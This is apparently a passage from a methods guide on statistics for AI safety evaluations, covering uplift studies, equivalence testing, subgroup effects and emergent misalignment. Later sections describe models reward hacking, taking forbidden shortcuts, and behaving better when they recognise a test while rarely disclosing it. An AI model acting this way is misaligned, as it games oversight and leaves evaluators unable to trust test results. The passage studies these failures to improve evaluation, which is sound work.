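OpenAI acknowledged part of the case against its own method, noting that standard statistics aim to limit false positives, while in tests for dangerous abilities a false negative may do far more harm. It also wrote that GPT-4 without refusals may increase experts' access to such information. OpenAI therefore did not claim that the model had no effect.

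"At most" sets an upper limit, though, and the study gave no interval to support it. If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, a significant one-sided result means that the 90% interval lay entirely above zero. The interval extends equally far on both sides of the estimate, so its upper end could have been as high as about 1.8 points, twice the estimate. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody had established how large a gain would be dangerous, so nobody could say whether 1.8 points was mild.

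The scoring may also have hidden some of the difference. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, notes that people who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who knew almost everything could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. Walsh also describes a RAND study from the same month with 15 teams of three. It found no significant difference either, but concluded that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack, which Walsh thinks may be an overstatement.

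#### Nine comparisons out of ten

Accuracy gave ten comparisons, one for each task in each group, and nine of them favoured GPT-4. A *sign test* asks how surprising that would be if the model made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses. Ten of them have nine heads and one has ten, so the probability is

(10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 = 1.1%

For the experts alone, all five comparisons favoured GPT-4, which has a probability of 1 in 32, as Marcus points out.

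These figures overstate the evidence because the comparisons are not independent. Each person did all five tasks, so if chance put a few especially capable experts in the GPT-4 cell, they would raise its score on every task. If a person's scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5 and there is no true effect, the chance that all five expert comparisons favour GPT-4 is 1 in 6, and the chance that at least nine of the ten comparisons do is 1 in 12. If the scores were perfectly correlated, each group's five comparisons would all go the same way, and all ten would favour GPT-4 a quarter of the time.

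A test on each person's total score avoids this problem because it counts each person once. The result in OpenAI's footnote is therefore better evidence of an effect than the count of nine out of ten.

#### Whether a null hypothesis can be proved

Marcus also wrote that "you can't prove a null hypothesis". This is true when the null hypothesis is an effect of exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that the effect lies within a given margin.

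OpenAI's study was too small to show equivalence within a narrow margin. Even if the two groups of experts had scored the same, the data would have ruled out only effects larger than about half a standard deviation. To show equivalence within 0.2 standard deviations, OpenAI would have needed about 430 people per cell. It kept the study small partly because every participant would learn something about creating biological threats.

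### What to assume until the evidence is in

When a study is inconclusive, someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and the decision depends on what they assume by default.

Many researchers presume that an intervention has no effect until a study shows one. Without this rule, anyone could block a useful product by suggesting a harm that nobody has had time to study, and a field that announced every chance difference would soon lose credibility. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's impact, on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents.

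*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) applied this default to a model that Amazon had not yet released. 527 people with little training wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans. The researchers declared a material uplift only if some score improved by at least 10% of its range and the improvement was significant after a Bonferroni correction. The same score had to meet both conditions in two separate comparisons, one for writing a plan from scratch and one for revising an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met the standard.

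A rule this strict makes it unlikely that a reported uplift is due to chance, but it is much less reliable at detecting a real one. If the model's true benefit were exactly 10% of the range, the observed benefit would fall below that about half the time in each comparison. The study would detect the uplift at most half the time, and only about a quarter of the time if the two comparisons were independent. Amazon added safeguards and reported that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds, but a result below these thresholds does not show that the uplift is small.

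The opposite default is to presume an effect until a study has bounded it. Developers choose the size of their own studies, so they have little reason to run a strong one if a weak one is enough for a release. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that studies of dangerous abilities should reverse the usual priorities. They recommend at least 95% power, lenient corrections for multiple outcomes with the raw p-values reported alongside, and an equivalence test before any claim of safety. Their example of an effect worth detecting is a fivefold increase in what people can do. That limit is generous, because Active Site's later trial with laboratory novices would pass with its upper bound of 2.62, even though it could not rule out that chatbots doubled the novices' success rate.

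*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applies the same default to ordinary improvements. It credits a method with an efficiency gain only if the method achieves non-inferior results and uses less of some resource.

However, this default can block almost everything. When Zhang and colleagues tried their release rule on small models that recognise handwritten digits, it rejected every update, including some from a series of runs in which further training had raised average accuracy. They had only 35 to 37 test images per digit and used a very cautious bound, so a new model would have had to beat the old one by about 38 percentage points on every digit. This was impossible because the old model was already about 95% accurate.

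A third approach is to weigh the consequences of false positives against those of missed effects. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, argue that every statistical decision depends on these consequences, whether or not anyone states them. They consider a Bonferroni correction justified only where real effects are very unlikely and false positives harm everyone concerned far more than missed effects do, conditions that a test for dangerous abilities rarely meets.

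#### One decision under three rules

*Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* sets out how to calculate the expected cost of errors. For the system prompt, with P as the probability that the prompt is harmful, it is

(1 − P) × chance of blocking a harmless prompt × cost of blocking it + P × chance of releasing a harmful prompt × cost of the harm

Suppose that P is 10% and that blocking a harmless prompt costs $100,000 in lost improvements. A harmful prompt worsens one of the five outcomes, by an amount that a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. The outcomes are independent, and the team considers three rules:

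- **Corrected:** block the prompt if any outcome is significantly worse at the 1% level.
- **Uncorrected:** block it if any outcome is significantly worse at the 5% level.
- **Bounded:** block it unless the data rule out a harm of that size on every outcome.

| Rule | Blocks a harmless prompt | Releases a harmful prompt | Expected cost if the harm costs $100,000 | If it costs $2 million | If it costs $10 million |
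|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 5% | 42% | $9,000 | $88,000 | $424,000 |
| Uncorrected | 23% | 16% | $22,000 | $53,000 | $183,000 |
| Bounded | 67% | 2% | $61,000 | $65,000 | $81,000 |

Each rule is the cheapest at one of the three costs. Abandoning the prompt without testing it would cost $90,000 on average, so at $2 million the corrected test is hardly better.

More data can matter as much as the choice of rule. With 82% more test items, the bounded rule would block a harmless prompt 20% of the time. If the harm were $2 million, the rule's expected cost would fall from $65,000 to about $26,000, slightly below that of the other two rules with the same data.

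The calculation makes the assumptions easy to dispute, but the team still has to supply them and may have little basis for the 10%. The team also bears the losses from delay, while its users bear most of the harm, so it would choose too lenient a rule if it counted only its own losses.

### Pooled and composite outcomes

Evaluators can avoid multiple tests by averaging their outcomes into one pooled score, such as total accuracy in OpenAI's study. If the scores on five tasks have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces the noise by 23%, which makes an effect common to all five easier to detect. *Methods for the analysis of multiple endpoints in small populations* (Ristl, 2019) notes that this gain can be useful when researchers can't recruit more people, but that the effects on the separate measures may differ in size or even direction.

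Pooling outcomes is riskier when the aim is to show no effect. If GPT-4 raised accuracy by 1 point on one task and did nothing on the other four, the average would rise by only 0.2 points. An equivalence test on the average with a margin of more than 0.2 points could then pass, even though that 1-point gain might be what someone planning an attack needed.

A *composite outcome* counts whether any of several events occurred. Heart trials often count patients who have a heart attack, have a stroke or die. The composite has more events than any of its parts, so a trial of a given size has more power. But the most frequent event can dominate the result. The FDA describes a kidney trial in which 52% of patients' first events were a doubling of the level of a substance in the blood and 29% were deaths. It warns that a treatment can improve a composite by preventing minor events while making a more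 serious one more common. It therefore tells researchers to examine each part.

The same could happen to the team. Suppose that in every 1,000 conversations the chatbot refuses 100 harmless questions and gives 2 dangerous answers, never in the same conversation. If the new prompt doubled the dangerous answers to 4, the composite failure rate would rise only from 10.2% to 10.4%.

Greenland and Hofman recommend hierarchical models, which estimate each outcome separately but pull the noisier estimates towards those for similar outcomes. The Active Site trial used a model that combined tasks this way to produce its pooled estimate. When the outcomes are related, the estimates are more accurate overall than if the team had analysed each one alone. But if the prompt caused harm only in other languages, the four unaffected outcomes would pull the estimate of that harm towards zero. So before pooling,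 the team needs a reason to expect the prompt to affect all five outcomes in similar ways.

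## Averages that hide opposite effects

An average can hide opposite effects within a single outcome as well as across several, because the share of harmful answers is itself an average over many kinds of request. Suppose half of the team's requests are in English and half are in other languages. The new prompt lowers the rate of harmful answers from 6% to 3% in English but raises it from 6% to 9% in the other languages. The overall rate stays at 6%, so with enough requests the prompt would pass an equivalence test at almost any margin, even though it made the chatbot more dangerous for people who use it in other languages.

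Statisticians call effects *heterogeneous* when they differ between groups, and they call the difference between two groups' effects an *interaction*. Here the effects are −3 and +3 percentage points, so the average effect is zero and the interaction is 6 percentage points.

### Two scaffolds that passed

A *scaffold* is a program that splits up a task, passes the pieces to a model and assembles the results. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether scaffolds change models' scores on safety benchmarks. Six models from early 2026 answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds:

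- **ReAct:** the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools, such as a calculator.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls to the model (the "workers") answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

The 2,617 questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 after removing empty answers and those from the wrong model version or prompt.

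Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold. Gringras had registered an equivalence margin of 2 pp before collecting the data. The 90% intervals for the change ran from −1.19 to −0.30 pp for ReAct and from −1.37 to −0.28 pp for the multi-agent scaffold. Both intervals exclude zero and lie inside the margin, so the data show that each scaffold lowered the average score, but by less than 2 pp.

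The results for each benchmark look quite different:

| Benchmark | Share of answers | Change with ReAct (pp) | Change with multi-agent (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 32% | −0.21 | −7.55 |
| Misconceptions | 32% | +0.63 | +4.13 |
| Refusals | 19% | −5.24 | −0.48 |
| Sycophancy | 17% | +0.28 | +2.06 |
| All four | 100% | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The multi-agent scaffold passed because its gains on misconceptions and sycophancy offset most of its loss on bias. If Gringras had left out the misconceptions benchmark, the average change would have been about −3.2 pp, which is outside the margin. The result therefore depends on how many questions came from each benchmark.

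The loss on the bias benchmark is also an average over two kinds of questions. Some come with a passage that contains the answer, while for others the correct response is that the answer is unknown. With the multi-agent scaffold, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the first kind and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the second. The critic's instructions to look for bias may have made the models too quick to answer "unknown", which would make them less useful but not more prejudiced. In a separate experiment, strong instructions to check for bias raised the share of "unknown" responses from 9.4% to 31.6% on questions whose passage contained the answer.

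Gringras treats the results for each benchmark as primary and the pooled figure as a summary. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier post about the study, Gringras called the multi-agent scaffold's overall equivalence "misleading".

### One scaffold, five models

The sycophancy benchmark asks for an opinion after the user has expressed one, and the score is the share of answers that do not simply agree. Gringras had usable results for five models:

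| Model | Asked directly | With map-reduce | Change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

With map-reduce, four of the five models scored between 29.8% and 33.4%, although their direct scores had ranged from 11% to 49%. The average hardly moved because some models started above that range and others below it.

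The pooled change narrowly failed the equivalence test, with a 90% interval from −1.54 to +2.07 pp. With the same estimate and about a tenth more questions, it would probably have passed. But the pooled change averages five models, and customers of a company that runs Opus 4.6 through this scaffold would still be using a much more sycophantic system.

An *interaction test* checks whether chance could explain such a difference between models. It divides the difference between two effects by the standard error of that difference:

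z = (effect 1 − effect 2) ÷ √(standard error 1² + standard error 2²)

With about 500 questions per model, the standard errors are roughly 2.5 pp for Llama 4 and 3.1 pp for Opus 4.6. The 35.6 pp difference between them is about nine standard errors, too large to be due to chance even though these are the two most extreme of the five models. The other three models' changes are all within 1.5 standard errors of zero.

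Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions that the models wrote for the workers. Opus 4.6 mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions for 50.4% of the items, and Llama 4 did so for 25.8%. Opus 4.6 resisted agreeing with the user 18.7% of the time when it mentioned them and 46.0% of the time when it didn't. This explanation is tentative because Gringras found the pattern after seeing the data, and the items that prompt a model to mention politics may also be the ones on which it tends to agree.

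### What the scaffold had changed

Averaged over all four benchmarks, map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 pp (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). Gringras traced what the scaffold sent to the workers and found that most of them never received the multiple-choice options. The options appeared in 75 of the 150 questions traced into the scaffold, but in no more than five of the inputs at any worker position. The workers answered open questions, and the final call then had to turn their answers into a choice. The drop therefore may not show that models become less safe when a scaffold splits up their work.

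Gringras next gave the options back to the workers on 200 questions about bias and misconceptions. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4. These percentages are rough, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%.

The earlier post concluded that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding". The later paper is rightly more careful. The new version also told the workers to consider the options, and Gringras ran it separately from the original, so restoring the missing options may not explain the whole recovery.

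An intervention often changes several things at once, and a test of the whole package can't show which of them mattered. The loss of 7.3 pp is a fair estimate for anyone who runs this scaffold on these benchmarks. It is weak evidence about scaffolds that pass the options along, or about everyday tasks that have no options.

A flat result is just as hard to attribute. In another of Gringras's experiments, models scored 19.6 pp higher on sycophancy questions when they answered in their own words than when they chose from options, although a different scoring method may explain part of that gap. Losing the options could therefore have raised sycophancy scores under map-reduce while splitting up the task lowered them. Checking this would require running the version with restored options on the sycophancy questions, which Gringras did not do.

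### Polite and commanding prompts

Effects can also differ from one question to the next. *Prompting Science Report 1*, a Wharton School study (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), tested whether being polite to a language model helps. The researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 difficult science questions, each 100 times beginning with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times beginning with "I order you to answer the following question".

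Meincke and colleagues counted a question as passed if the model answered it correctly every time, at least 90 times or at least 51 times. For GPT-4o, the share of questions passed differed between the two wordings by 0, 3.5 and 4.0 pp on these standards, and none of the differences was significant. They describe the average differences as negligible, but their data are too imprecise to show this, since the 95% interval for the 4.0 pp difference extends to 8.1 pp. For GPT-4o mini, the polite wording did significantly better on one standard, by 6.6 pp.

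"Please" raised GPT-4o's success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 percentage points on another.

Some of this spread is noise, and the 100 repetitions make it possible to work out how much. The standard error of the difference between two success rates, each from 100 runs, is at most

√(0.25 ÷ 100 + 0.25 ÷ 100) = 0.071, or 7.1 pp

If the wording made no difference to any question, the largest of the 198 gaps would typically be no more than about 21 pp. Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest gaps in each direction, and all 20 are at least 22 pp. Seventeen remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 198 tests. Chance therefore can't explain most of these large gaps, but it probably inflates them, because a question is more likely to make such a list when chance has added to a real effect.

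This calculation assumes that the 100 runs are independent. Meincke and colleagues set the models to pick the most likely next word each time, so much of the variation between runs may come from how the servers process requests. If the polite runs of a question went out together and the commanding runs went out later, a change on the server could look like an effect of politeness. Running the polite wording twice, at different times, would show how much results shift when the wording stays the same. The researchers do not report doing this.

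Whether the average or the single question matters more depends on the user. Someone who asks a new question each time can't know which wording will suit it, so the average effect is more useful to them. A company that sends the same instruction, such as one for sorting customers' emails, thousands of times a day needs to know the effect on that instruction.

### Testing whether effects differ

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, asks researchers to state which subgroups they examined, why, and whether they had planned to in advance. They should also test whether the effect differs between subgroups, and report the size of the difference with its confidence interval.

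Many researchers instead test each group separately and compare whether the results are significant. Suppose the team's prompt lowers harmful answers by 3 pp in English and by 1.5 pp in other languages, with a standard error of 1.4 pp for each. The first effect is significant and the second is not, so the team might conclude that the prompt works only in English. But the difference between the effects is 1.5 pp with a standard error of 2.0 pp, which chance could easily explain. In *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004) found a significant effect in only one subgroup in 7% to 64% of their simulations, depending on the design of the trial.

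A non-significant interaction does not show that the effects are the same. To claim that a prompt is harmless in every language, the team needs an equivalence test for each language.

When there are many groups, evaluators should report how much the effects vary as well as their average. Noise makes estimated effects look more varied than the true effects are, so they have to subtract it:

variance of true effects = variance of estimated effects − average squared standard error

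For the five models on the sycophancy benchmark, the estimated effects have a standard deviation of 12.9 pp, and the typical standard error is about 2.9 pp. Removing the sampling error leaves a standard deviation between models of √(12.9² − 2.9²), or about 12.6 pp. This estimate is rough because there are only five models, but "an average change of +0.4 pp, with a standard deviation of about 13 pp between models" is much more informative than the average alone.

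### What an interaction test costs

Interactions are usually much harder to detect than average effects. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a rule of thumb in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose a study has N observations, split evenly between two arms and two groups, and σ is the standard deviation of a single observation. Then

standard error of the average effect = 2σ ÷ √N

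standard error of the interaction = 4σ ÷ √N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect because the interaction compares four sets of N/4 observations instead of two sets of N/2. If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error, so the study needs 4² = 16 times as many observations to detect it with the same power as the average effect.

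The team would need about 8,200 requests per arm to detect a fall in harmful answers from 6% to 5%. If the fall were 1.25 percentage points in English and 0.75 in other languages, detecting the difference between the two would take about 131,000 requests per arm. With only 8,200, the team would have about a 10% chance of detecting it. Gelman adds that the few significant results from such a test would, on average, overstate the difference more than threefold.

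The figure of 16 depends on the assumption that the effects are fairly similar. The first three rows here are Gelman's examples:

| Effects in the two groups | Average | Interaction | Data needed to detect the interaction, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 and 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 and 0 | 20 | 40 | The same |
| 20 and −20 | 0 | 40 | No amount of data would reveal an average effect |

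Large opposite effects can therefore be detected with relatively few requests, if the team tests for them. If the prompt lowered harmful answers from 6% to 3% in English and raised them to 9% in other languages, about 980 requests per arm would give the team an 80% chance of detecting the interaction.

Ruling out smaller differences requires large samples. Showing equivalence within 0.5 pp takes 39,000 requests per arm for a single test, so showing it separately in each of five languages takes about 195,000 per arm, and still more for a good chance of passing all five. Gringras's study was large overall, but by its own planning calculation, a test of a single combination of model, scaffold and benchmark had at least an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the drop was about 5.8 pp or more.

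### False effects from searching

The main objection to subgroup analysis is that anyone who divides the data in enough ways will find an effect somewhere. An evaluator who tests 198 questions at the 5% level should expect about ten false positives even if the wording makes no difference to any of them. Gelman warns that researchers who don't find a main effect often use interactions to claim success anyway.

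*The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials*, a review of trials that found no overall benefit, recommends limiting the number of subgroups, using formal interaction tests and reporting how many false positives to expect. It also notes that some researchers now use a significance threshold of 0.10 instead of 0.05, because missing a real difference may be worse than a false alarm. For AI safety, the looser threshold makes sense for choosing what to retest, but a result that passes only that threshold is weak evidence of harm.

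*Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* describes ICEMAN, a checklist for judging claimed subgroup effects. Its criteria include whether the researchers correctly predicted the direction of the difference, whether earlier evidence supports it, and whether chance is an unlikely explanation. Gringras had planned to test whether scaffolds affect models differently, and chance can't explain the gap between Opus 4.6 and Llama 4. But Gringras had not predicted which models would improve and which would get worse. The study is therefore strong evidence that models can respond to the same scaffold in opposite ways, but it gives little basis for predicting how the next model will respond.

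AI evaluators can easily repeat a test on the groups that stood out, which medical researchers can rarely do. Meincke and colleagues could run their 20 most extreme questions another 100 times with each wording. That would take 4,000 requests, about a tenth of the number in their original comparison for GPT-4o. Gaps caused by chance would mostly disappear, and real ones would remain, though they would probably be a little smaller.

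## Effects that appear only under other conditions

When a prompt helps in English and does harm in other languages, splitting the results by language reveals both effects, because the test included both kinds of request. No analysis can reveal an effect under conditions that the test left out. Suppose all the team's requests were typed messages, which make up 90% of such requests in real use, while the other 10% come with an uploaded document. The change in the overall share of harmful answers is then

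overall change = 0.9 × change without documents + 0.1 × change with documents

Suppose a very large test puts the change for typed messages within 0.1 pp of zero. If the rate for requests with documents was also 6% under the old prompt, it could have fallen by up to 6 pp or risen by up to 94 pp. The overall change could therefore be anywhere from −0.7 to +9.5 pp. Testing an unlimited number of typed messages would narrow this range only to −0.6 to +9.4 pp. The extremes are far-fetched, but to exclude them the team has to test requests with documents or explain why the prompt would affect those requests in the same way as typed messages.

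### Eight questions and a code template

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In the original case, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examines several remedies that had looked successful in standard tests.

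One remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat answers in different proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mixture. They trained three models per mixture with different random seeds, and six for the mixtures with 20%, 50% and 90% insecure code. They then asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each.

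They then repeated the questions with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a string in the Python programming language. The questions still had nothing to do with code, but the format resembled the insecure examples. The shares of misaligned answers were:

| Model | Standard questions, all mixtures up to 90% insecure code | With the template, 20% insecure code | With the template, 90% insecure code |
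|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The standard test was precise. Three models gave a total of 2,400 answers per mixture, so even if 0.4% were misaligned, the upper end of a 90% interval would be only about 0.6%, treating the answers as independent. An evaluator with an equivalence margin of 1 percentage point could have concluded that the insecure code had no meaningful effect on GPT-4o. With the template, the effect was more than 20 times that margin. The template alone can't explain the difference, because GPT-4o without the extra training gave no misaligned answers in that format.

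These rates do not predict how often users would get bad answers, because earlier researchers selected the eight questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate in the original research was 20% on those eight but 6% on a broader set of 48. The comparison between formats is more reliable, since it uses the same questions for each format.

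#### Poisonous fish

In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues made the good and bad examples as alike as possible. They generated 3,000 fish recipes that each contained a poisonous ingredient and 3,000 harmless recipes without fish. They fine-tuned models on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous, then asked each of the eight questions in two versions, one ordinary and one that referred to fish or the sea.

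None of the mixtures led to misaligned answers on the ordinary versions. With the mixture containing 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

The researchers also ran TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and the model scored as well as the original GPT-4o. An evaluator would have found no effect on two different measures, because neither mentioned fish. Adding outcome measures lets an evaluator detect more kinds of behaviour, but it doesn't test the model under more conditions.

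#### A remedy that mostly worked

Developers can also try to repair a model after the bad training. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on 10,000 helpful chat examples. GPT-4o's misaligned answers then almost disappeared from the standard test. With the template, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, or roughly ten out of 2,400, compared with one without it. Those ten came from only two of the eight questions. This is reasonable evidence that some misalignment remained, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how much.

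The remedies that Dubiński and colleagues tested are also a large improvement. In the original research, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on standard questions and 65% of the time on code-like versions. Dubiński and colleagues stress that the remedies often eliminate misalignment on ordinary questions and also reduce it when the cue is present, so developers have good reason to use them. But a clean result on the standard test does not show that no misalignment remains.

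#### A published null result

The original emergent misalignment paper included control models trained on the same insecure code as the misaligned ones, but with requests that gave a legitimate purpose for the code, such as teaching a security course. These control models showed no broad misalignment. The paper suggested that the legitimate purpose explained the code without implying bad intentions.

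Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on these examples seven times. They too found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they presented each question as material for a class, an average of 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Seven control models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either format, so the classroom wording alone did not cause the misalignment. The original null result was correct for the standard questions but did not extend to questions that resembled the training examples.

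With the classroom wording, only 0.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. A condition that reveals an effect in one model may therefore reveal almost nothing in another, so evaluators need to test it on the model they intend to release.

### Chat tests and agentic tests

The insecure-code experiments used small amounts of deliberately bad data. Dubiński and colleagues also describe a result from a more realistic setting, which MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025). The models in that study learned to *reward hack*, meaning they got high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. They then became misaligned more broadly.

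Dubiński and colleagues next gave the models safety training based on human feedback, using chat-like prompts. They report that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on agentic tests, in which a model takes a series of actions. At that maximum, a model that had misbehaved in 20% of runs before the safety training would still misbehave in 14% afterwards.

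The chat-like tests resembled the prompts used in the safety training, so they showed the training at its best. This can easily happen, because the team that chooses the training prompts and the team that chooses the test questions often have the same idea of a typical request.

Developers increasingly sell models as agents, so tests of single questions cover less of what the models do. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model might answer the first request well but provide harmful information after the user has gradually changed the context.

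### When a model recognises a test

Being tested is also a condition. If a model behaves differently when it classifies a situation as a test, a finding of no effect applies to its behavior in tests and may not hold in ordinary use.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) sets out the evidence. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

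A model's answers don't reliably show whether it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy think tank IAPS, cites the institute's tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this *evaluation invariance* and argues that developers should measure how much evaluation awareness changes behaviour, as well as how often it occurs. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

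#### Measuring the effect of awareness

One way to measure the effect is to tell the model it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The earlier Fable 5.1 did so in 57% and 53% of runs, respectively. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers only one task.

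Awareness of being evaluated can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test checked whether an agent respected warnings it came across while working. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in real use. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

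What the models thought the test was for seems to have mattered most. They respected the warning in 61.3% of the runs in which they guessed the test's purpose correctly. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they respected the warning in only 22.8% of runs, presumably because they took it for a trick. A clearer warning might produce both a correct guess and good behaviour, so this comparison alone can't show that the guess caused the behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen therefore gave models a description of the test's purpose, and found that correct and incorrect descriptions shifted success substantially in opposite directions.

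They also found no significant change from telling the models only that they were being evaluated. This may still be compatible with the large change in Fable 5.2, because peralice added a line stating what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a benchmark.

#### How awareness can hide a change

If r is the share of test runs in which the model behaves as it would under observation, then

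measured rate = r × rate under observation + (1 − r) × rate in ordinary use

Suppose a model recognises 40% of test runs as tests, and misbehaves in 2% of runs when it thinks it is being tested and 10% when it doesn't. The measured rate is 6.8%. More training then raises the share of test runs it recognises to 80% and its misbehaviour in ordinary use to 26%. The measured rate is now 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 26%, which is still 6.8%. A larger test would measure that 6.8% more precisely but wouldn't reveal that misbehaviour in ordinary use had more than doubled.

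To check whether an intervention's effect depends on the model knowing it is being tested, evaluators can state the test's purpose in half the runs of each arm and see whether the effect changes. They can also compare test results with records from real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, although the two can be matched only approximately. Replaying real conversations is only a partial solution. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a model can notice inconsistencies in its tools' simulated responses and conclude that the scenario is artificial.

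Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence of a failure, even when the model thinks the situation is simulated. A clean result is weaker evidence of safety if the model recognised the test, because a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being observed would produce the same result as a safe one.

### Choosing the conditions

Before testing, the team with the new system prompt should write down the conditions its claim is meant to cover. If it wants to say that the prompt is harmless for its customers, the list might include typed messages, uploaded documents, long conversations, coding requests and tasks in which the model uses tools. The team can check the chatbot's traffic records to see how common each condition is, and may also find uses it hadn't thought of.

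The team should then draw test items from the whole list. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to test many conditions lightly than one condition heavily. The 2,400 answers that Dubiński and colleagues collected for one mixture could have covered 24 formats with 100 answers each. If a format raised the rate of misaligned answers to 3%, 100 answers would include at least one of them 95% of the time. At the 22.3% rate they found with the template, 100 answers would almost certainly include some. But 100 answers per format are too few to establish equivalence within a narrow margin, so the team should do more testing on any format that stands out and on those that matter most to its users.

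If a team wants to make a claim about conditions in general, the number of conditions it tests limits what it can conclude. If it picks 60 formats at random and finds a problem in none, up to 5% of formats could still be harmful, by the same rule that bounds rare events. Collecting more answers in each format would not lower that figure.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find an uncommon trigger. If one format in 1,000 sets off bad behaviour, a random sample of 60 has only a 6% chance of including it. The team therefore needs to add conditions it has specific reason to suspect, starting with those that resemble the intervention's own material. For a fine-tuned model, that means questions in the format, style and subject matter of the training examples. The team with the system prompt can choose conditions based on the prompt's text. For example, if the new wording contains a special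 instruction for fiction, the team should test requests that present something dangerous as part of a story.

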